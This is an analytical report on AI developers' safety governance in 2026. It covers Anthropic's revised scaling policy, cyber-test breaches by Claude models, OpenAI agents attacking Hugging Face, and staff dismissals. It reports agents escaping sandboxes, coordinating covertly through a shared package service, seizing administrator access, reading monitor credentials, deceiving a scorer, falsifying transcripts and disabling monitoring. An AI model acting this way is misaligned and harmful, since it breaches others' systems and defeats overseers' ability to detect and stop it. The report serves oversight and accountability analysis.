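Version 2.2 tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to particular capabilities. When a model needed the third level (ASL-3) and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the chief executive and the officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If no such measures were available, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could not store them securely. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until it had the required security.

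In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this scheme with version 3.0. It kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards, so the new version mainly changed what the company had promised for more capable models.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Restrict the model and pause training of comparable ones | Delay only under certain conditions about competitors |
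| Safeguards for future models | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry, and public goals for Anthropic |
| Main documents | A Capability Report and a Safeguards Report | A Risk Report on all deployed models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| When the board and the Trust hear of a decision | Before Anthropic moves forward | Promptly after approval |
| Outside checks | Annual review of procedure, and expert advice | Annual review of procedure, and review of Risk Reports in limited cases |

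Anthropic's policy now requires it to delay a very capable model in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay then lasts as long as Anthropic keeps a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The second is when every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither case covers a close race in which some companies have weak safeguards, which is the situation that worried Anthropic enough to rewrite the policy. Later versions add that Anthropic remains free to pause at other times and would "strongly consider" doing so.

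The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and government policy. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will help departments coordinate across reporting lines. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. In April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0, it reported meeting two of them. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects, which will be a better test because launching a project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to produce.

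In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The reports also cover some models that only staff use. In their comparison on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, Williams and Freund say they know of no other frontier company that explains its decisions in such a structured way.

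An outsider must check a Risk Report only if it has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, or if the Trust asks for a review. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its models did not yet require outside review but that it was already running pilots. Williams and Freund objected that the company would be "grading its own homework" in the meantime. The Trust's power to ask for a review, which it gained in April, partly answers their objection, provided the trustees use it.

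Employees are the other check on redactions. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July, it has been required to share it with only 200 employees, and it gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information as reasons for the change. Two hundred readers is still a lot, but the policy doesn't specify who chooses them.

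### The argument over the pledge to pause

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic gave two further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, especially for biological weapons, so crossing one had not persuaded governments or competitors to act. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

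Williams and Freund mention that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Schuett made a similar point about commitments to pause when he argued for internal auditors.

The collective argument is convincing for security against foreign intelligence services, which is very expensive and may need government help. It is less convincing for other measures that Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations. One is that companies whose models can automate research should restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with them. Anthropic could apply such controls to its own chief executive whatever its competitors did, although the controls might slow its research. Williams and Freund likewise suggest that the company could have promised minimum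 staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval for models above a certain capability.

Critics of the rewrite also objected that a rule does not bind a company that can rewrite it under pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, responded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had stated that it might weaken key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the post replied that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

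Version 2.2 supports both of them. In the main body, Anthropic stated flatly that it would pause training in the circumstances described there, but a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. The first version of the policy had limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", so Anthropic had already widened it once.

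The timing of the rewrite also supports the critics, because Anthropic removed a rule just as it was about to matter. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was getting harder. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one and turned the requirement to make a safety case into a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic must have been drafting the new version for some time, however, and it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

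Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the footnote to avoid pausing, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. That is better than a promise the company would have broken. But their comparison leaves out a pledge that somebody else could enforce, such as one Anthropic could weaken only with the Trust's approval.

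Breaking Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily violate California's SB 53, because the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties.

### The breaches of summer 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, for which Anthropic had deliberately left off their cyber safeguards. They could reach the internet because of a configuration error in another company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

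Anthropic disclosed these three cases itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another on August 4. In its tests, Mythos 5 again ran without cyber safeguards and took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error could not explain these actions. Better isolation might have prevented the three earlier breaches, but this case also raises the question of how the model behaves when it has legitimate access.

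At least three months passed between the earliest misconfigured test and Anthropic's disclosure. The dates alone do not show whether nobody noticed the breaches or someone did and the report stalled. The difference matters for the policy because better monitoring would solve the first problem, while the second would require a named person to receive such reports and act on them.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk training environments, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reported that the company confirmed on August 31 that testing would resume. Anthropic planned to improve containment and monitoring, change the models, and set new rules for outside testers. It also temporarily reassigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

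The secondment shows that management could quickly find staff for security once it decided to. The interview studies described product teams whose managers would not give up even a little time for this kind of work. However, a secondment is usually temporary, and the engineers may return to their product teams once the alarm has passed.

Little in the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have applied to this case. Its steps for approving a Risk Report cover models that customers or staff use, and it has no procedure for giving an outside tester access to a model without safeguards. The officer might count that as a "relevant" deployment decision or review the contract, but the policy doesn't explicitly require either. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to preparing for security incidents and running exercises for them, but the governance section of version 3.0 omitted this commitment. Anthropic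 may still run such exercises under other rules.

After the breaches, Anthropic also had to answer for what its models had done in an environment run by another company, where the error occurred. Rules for outside testers can narrow this gap between accountability and control if they specify who checks the internet connection before a test begins and who may stop the test. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident by September 9.

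Anthropic was reviewing the incidents itself and planned to work on an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had already published METR's review of its own incident.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Williams and Freund had wanted more unilateral promises of this kind in February.

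Embedded evaluators could see things that the policy's outside reviewers cannot. An outside reviewer receives a Risk Report that the company has already written and has about 30 days to comment on it. An embedded evaluator could read test transcripts as they arrive and ask, for example, why three runs out of 200 had gaps in their logs. But evaluators who share an office with researchers for months may come to see problems as the researchers do. Critics of the three lines model say the same of risk staff in banks.

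It is unclear how far Anthropic had carried out the commitment by December 2026. Version 3.4 of the policy predates the commitment and contains no role for embedded evaluators. The rules for outside reviewers would be a reasonable starting point, since they bar anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic and let reviewers publish criticism if they protect confidential information. Anthropic would also have to decide whether an evaluator who sees something alarming can report it directly to the Trust or must first go to the officer who approved the work.

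## Who was responsible for oversight when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and each was supposed to work alone without internet access. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its models were probably involved, and said so publicly the next day.

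The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. Most of the activity came from agents running on a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble several times since May.

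### The limits of the two reports

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published an outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents.

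The researchers investigated the agents, not OpenAI's staff. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, June 26 to July 13, and they looked almost entirely at July 7 onwards. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers state that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting.

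Almost everything the public knows about which staff saw which warning comes from OpenAI. The company had a reason to understate its mistakes, because state attorneys general were already asking it to preserve documents. But it disclosed several embarrassing facts and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would determine which safeguards were active, whether training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would work. Holding people accountable also requires knowing who received each warning and what they did about it.

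### Who ran the test environment and who watched it

OpenAI's researchers ran training and tests in a shared system that gave each agent its own closed workspace. Restrictions varied because some tasks needed limited access to the web or to software packages. OpenAI describes this system in detail, but its account of the environment and of the company's response does not name a team or executive who owned the system. OpenAI also does not say who approved the ExploitGym runs or who judged that the isolation would hold against the prototype. In Schuett's version of the three lines model, both decisions would belong by default to the research lead responsible for the prototype, and OpenAI may well have had such a lead.

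OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. This is a common reason for leaving safeguards off, but without them, isolation and monitoring were the only protection for other people's computers.

OpenAI had two kinds of monitoring. A cybersecurity tool monitored the network for suspicious activity and alerted on-call staff. Separate software scanned the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but OpenAI had used it mainly on coding agents its employees used, and much less on research runs. This gap mattered because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the test's automated scorer, and some wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it.

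The Preparedness Framework probably did not provide the missing oversight. Most of its steps lead up to a release, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. The company says that its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the investigation and the remedies, but does not say whether either had heard about the warnings before the attack.

OpenAI had previously paused a long-running model after incidents involving its conduct. It is unclear whether anyone applied that experience to ExploitGym, where the prototype also worked for long periods and rarely gave up.

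### Five warnings

The most important warnings involved Artifactory, a shared service from which agents could install software. The agents discovered that they could also use it to leave messages for each other.

| Date | What staff learned | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
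| June 27 | An alert led on-call staff to agents that were scanning the internal network and using the message board | The test did not need to stop | Let it continue |
| July 5 | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | A security breach with flaws to repair | Took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI might be an affected customer | Asked Hugging Face about OpenAI's data |
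| July 19 | An alert showed unusual account activity | Unexpected model behaviour in ExploitGym | Began stopping the runs that day |

The attack on Hugging Face began about six and a half weeks after the observations in May, and two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue.

### Work that nobody had to do

In some of these failures, nobody had been assigned a necessary task. The clearest example is that OpenAI had no general requirement to monitor agents' reasoning in research runs. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had introduced by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its detection methods with the benefit of hindsight.

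Training seems to have had the same problem. When OpenAI reviewed old training records after the attack, it found that agents had increasingly learned to probe the systems around them, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Some had been rewarded for this, which teaches a model to repeat the behaviour. Staff could have seen the pattern earlier if someone had been responsible for checking the records.

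The test also contained faulty tasks. In OpenAI's trials, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, but OpenAI does not disclose when it learned this or whether anyone had to check the tasks before a run.

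It is harder to tell who had the authority to order a stop. OpenAI writes that on June 27 the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which suggests that someone else could have made the decision, but it doesn't say who. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but after the attack it promised to clarify who may pause work and which teams must take part in a response. Staff were probably unsure about this in June.

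### Signals that staff saw and explained away

In other cases, staff had the information but misjudged it. On June 27, the monitoring tool worked, and responders traced the activity to the right test and found the message board. They still concluded that the test could continue.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. They may have thought that hacking was normal in a hacking test, although scanning OpenAI's own network was not part of the task. If so, familiar rule-breaking had come to look acceptable, as in the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

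On July 5, responders treated the takeover of Artifactory as a software fault. They removed the shared password, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. This was competent security work, but it didn't address why the agents had taken control of the system or whether they would try again. The cyber tests restarted on July 7, and agents reached the internet just after midnight (UTC) on July 8.

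OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This agrees with Weick's observation that people notice what they have the concepts and roles to act on. A security engineer has a procedure for a flaw in a server, but may have none for a model that keeps looking for flaws.

OpenAI's interpretation of the attack on July 17 is more forgivable. Hugging Face has many users, and OpenAI had an ordinary reason to ask whether the attack had exposed its data. But twelve days earlier, responders had found that OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal system during a hacking test. Nobody seems to have connected that finding with the attack on Hugging Face by an unidentified AI agent until the July 19 alert led to a wider investigation.

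### Where the record is too thin

The May warning could have failed in either way. The team that saw the forbidden internet access may have had nobody to report it to, because nobody had been assigned to take such reports. Or the team may have thought the access was harmless, or reported it to someone who did. OpenAI doesn't disclose which team saw the access or what that team did next.

It is also unclear what happened to the information that responders gathered on June 27. OpenAI writes that in early July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet on-call staff had found the board eight days before the Artifactory investigation. The staff may have had no duty to tell those leaders, or may have sent a report that the leaders did not read or did not understand.

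OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether its leaders had never heard of the message board or had heard of it and thought it unimportant. In the first case, the company needed a rule about what on-call staff must report, but that rule would have achieved nothing in the second. The internal record of the June 27 alert, with a list of who received it, would probably settle the question. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July, but it has not said whether that affected who received such reports.

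### From alert to shutdown

The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the cybersecurity monitoring tool. Responders first had to work out what was happening, but OpenAI also lacked a quick way to halt every run of a given test and is now building one.

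OpenAI blocked the test completely on July 20 and contacted Hugging Face the same day. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. Four days later, staff shut down a little-used version from the same family, which suggests that nobody had a complete list of running versions at the start.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation runs, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. The most useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm.

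In June, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue. They could hardly have called the alert false, because they had traced it to real agents on a real message board. Kroll and colleagues recommend agreeing on this kind of rule in advance. The rule's weak point is the word "expected", because OpenAI has not published what happens to someone who lets a run continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

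OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. The list will include attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so it would have covered the warnings in May and June.

OpenAI also paused training more widely in August, and again in late September after another escape from a test environment. The pauses show that the company's leaders were willing to accept delays, but the measures taken before the September escape had not solved the problem.

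OpenAI has since proposed making safety cases a condition for training. A safety case for the ExploitGym runs would have required someone to argue in advance that the isolation would hold against the prototype. The argument might still have been wrong, but there would have been an author, and probably a reviewer, to ask for an explanation.

All this monitoring depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, where agents had made it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But according to California's complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had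 been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### The Australian health portal

Another case concerns the duty to tell a victim. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that held statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on September 10, so it waited at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks.

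OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found evidence linking the two incidents. But Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI needed its help to understand the attack. Australia may have had no way to find out unless OpenAI told it.

Some delay is reasonable while a company confirms what its agent did. It is unclear whether this delay happened because nobody had the job of notifying Australia or because someone judged the matter less urgent. The first explanation is plausible because OpenAI's August report listed notifying affected parties among the decisions for which it still had to clarify responsibility.

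### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its business, OpenAI Group. No court has ruled on the state's allegations, and news outlets do not seem to have reported any later filings.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public into thinking its tests were strictly controlled, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal safety rules, according to the Russian-language report *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI из-за атаки ИИ-агентов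 на Hugging Face* (2026). If true, this would be an example of policy–practice decoupling.

Bonta blames OpenAI's culture, which he says "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The public record fits this claim but does not prove it. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests two days after discovering the takeover of Artifactory. It may have put speed ahead of caution, or responders may have believed they had fixed the problem. Internal messages about the decision would be better evidence than the dates.

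The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring signs and missing them are different faults, and the state has not yet had to choose between them. The state also writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI, however, writes in its technical report that its own alert led it to stop the tests on July 19, before it knew of any connection to Hugging Face. Both accounts support the view that OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

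Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and so may include minor cases. The state says it can't judge how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The complaint says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA.

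OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. According to Myrow, he denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the attorney general's office, said the company had briefed the office several times, and said it had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. His description of the industry is fair, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June.

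The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state could count violations in other ways, though. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it monitors its agents would probably matter more.

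The case could also produce better evidence about who was responsible. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, could give a fuller account of what happened. Those documents could reveal who received the June 27 alert and who approved the July 7 restart, although a settlement before trial might keep them private. The complaint names the two organisations and leaves room for 100 unidentified defendants, so for now it holds the company to account but doesn't identify who inside it was responsible.

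### Tests run by a contractor

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's models did so in a test environment run by another company, so the two companies shared responsibility for oversight.

In such a test, the developer decides which model to supply and whether to leave its safeguards on. The contractor runs the environment and is likely to see trouble first. The contractor may not know what the developer has seen the model do before, and the developer may not know how well the contractor has blocked internet access. In Grote and colleagues' terms, each has only part of the control and can plausibly regard the other as accountable.

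OpenAI's researchers and security staff at least worked for the same chief executive, who could order them to share what they knew. Two separate companies would have only their contract to require this, so it would need to specify who reads the alerts and who tells the owner of any system the model enters.

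## How staff raise safety concerns and what happens to them

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats described this exchange, citing *The New York Times*, in a letter to Sam Altman on October 29, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier congressional letter in August.

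If the account is accurate, the two employees went to people with the power to act and failed to persuade them. They could have gone to someone else, but staff's legal protection and the listener's duty to respond depend a lot on who the listener is.

### Six routes for a concern

The table shows the position of an employee in California, where several of the largest developers are based and SB 53 applies.

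| Route | Who must answer | What protects the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Whoever the company's own rules name, if anyone | SB 53, for certain safety staff and certain dangers |
| Internal hotline or committee | A large developer must investigate and send monthly updates | Anonymity, and SB 53 within the same limits |
| Board | Directors must receive regular summaries of hotline reports, but owe the employee no reply | Company policy, and probably SB 53 |
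| Regulator | The company, if the regulator investigates | SB 53, for reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority |
| Press | Nobody | The journalist's promise to keep a source secret |
| Resignation | Nobody | The employee has no job left to lose, but may still have equity and confidentiality duties |

Employees don't have to take these routes in order, and SB 53 lets them go straight to the attorney general. A manager can usually act fastest but may be responsible for meeting the launch date. A journalist is independent of the company but can't stop a launch.

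Outside safety organisations such as METR fit none of these rows, because an evaluator the company has invited in is neither a regulator nor a journalist. In 2026, OpenAI and three of its staff disagreed about what employees could tell such an evaluator.

### Equity and silence at OpenAI

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticised the company could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it tried to build AGI. The company asked him to sign a promise never to disparage it, and he would lose his equity within 60 days if he didn't. He refused, although the equity was worth nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

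OpenAI threatened to take back pay that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement to stay silent. Companies often offer departing employees extra money for their silence instead, which they can turn down without becoming poorer. Those who signed OpenAI's agreement could not complain about it publicly, which helped keep it out of the news.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly criticized the company. After press reports that month, OpenAI removed the equity clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from their non-disparagement promises. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and Altman said he had not known about the clause. Kokotajlo welcomed the change but found it worrying that leaders who had signed off on the policy claimed not to know about it. An internal hotline would probably have achieved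 little here, since the people running it would have worked for the company that wrote the agreements.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. By his account, he had written a memo warning that foreign spies could steal OpenAI's model weights and research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to the board, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so.

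OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. He had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He says he first removed everything confidential, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge. He also says OpenAI told him he would have only been warned if he hadn't written the security memo. He refused to sign the exit papers, which meant giving up equity worth close to $1 million.

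OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal and has disputed his description of its security. But other employees seem to have shared his worries. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, says five people told reporters that staff had raised security problems with OpenAI's leaders and directors since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. A spokesperson said OpenAI invests heavily in security. These reports support the memo's substance but don't establish why OpenAI dismissed its author.

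If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the warning he received may have done as much damage as his dismissal. OpenAI's former directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them. A board in that position needs to hear from staff directly, and staff will stop writing to directors if the company disciplines them for it.

### The right-to-warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, whereas many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

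- Companies should not forbid criticism of their risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
- Staff and former staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as critics protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

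The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. That would be a serious problem, because safety staff can't assess a model if colleagues exclude them from those meetings.

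The signatories had tried to limit the principle by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. But they did not say who would judge whether a process was adequate or had failed, so Achiam's objection still applies to the hardest cases.

### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Wang co-led its work on safety cases. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni was also involved in the investigation. Both men studied monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning.

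In summer 2026, researchers at several companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed his group's proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak also communicated with Greenblatt about METR's investigation, on OpenAI's Slack and on the private messaging app Signal.

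These details come from a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in the three researchers and others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal gives the date as October 1.

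| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same |
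| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she asked for its removal, later opened one email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being the source of the Astra story, which they said had undermined their own work on monitorability. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. They urged the company to admit outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable, and set out clearly how staff may work with external organisations.

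OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express quoted. It said an investigation had found that the researchers violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had also uncovered a breach of trust beyond what they described. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

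OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the researchers broke, what information was involved or who received it. It generally keeps employment matters private, and publicly describing confidential information to prove that someone leaked it would expose it further. But neither reason explains why, according to the researchers, OpenAI did not give them a written explanation either.

The researchers' account has gaps too. They have not published their messages with Greenblatt, some of which no longer exist, so outsiders can't check what they shared. It is also unclear whether Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt covered sending him a document. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

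OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. On October 13, federal agents arrested one of its engineers. Prosecutors have charged the engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. No public evidence connects that case to the three researchers.

The two accounts of the dismissals may partly describe the same conduct. A message to an outside expert about how a model hides its reasoning is a safety discussion, but it may also disclose company information. OpenAI can sincerely believe that it punished only the disclosure, while the researchers' former colleagues conclude that such discussions put their careers at risk.

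Balesni first wrote that OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He later said that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The public facts fit a clumsy leak inquiry about as well as they fit retaliation.

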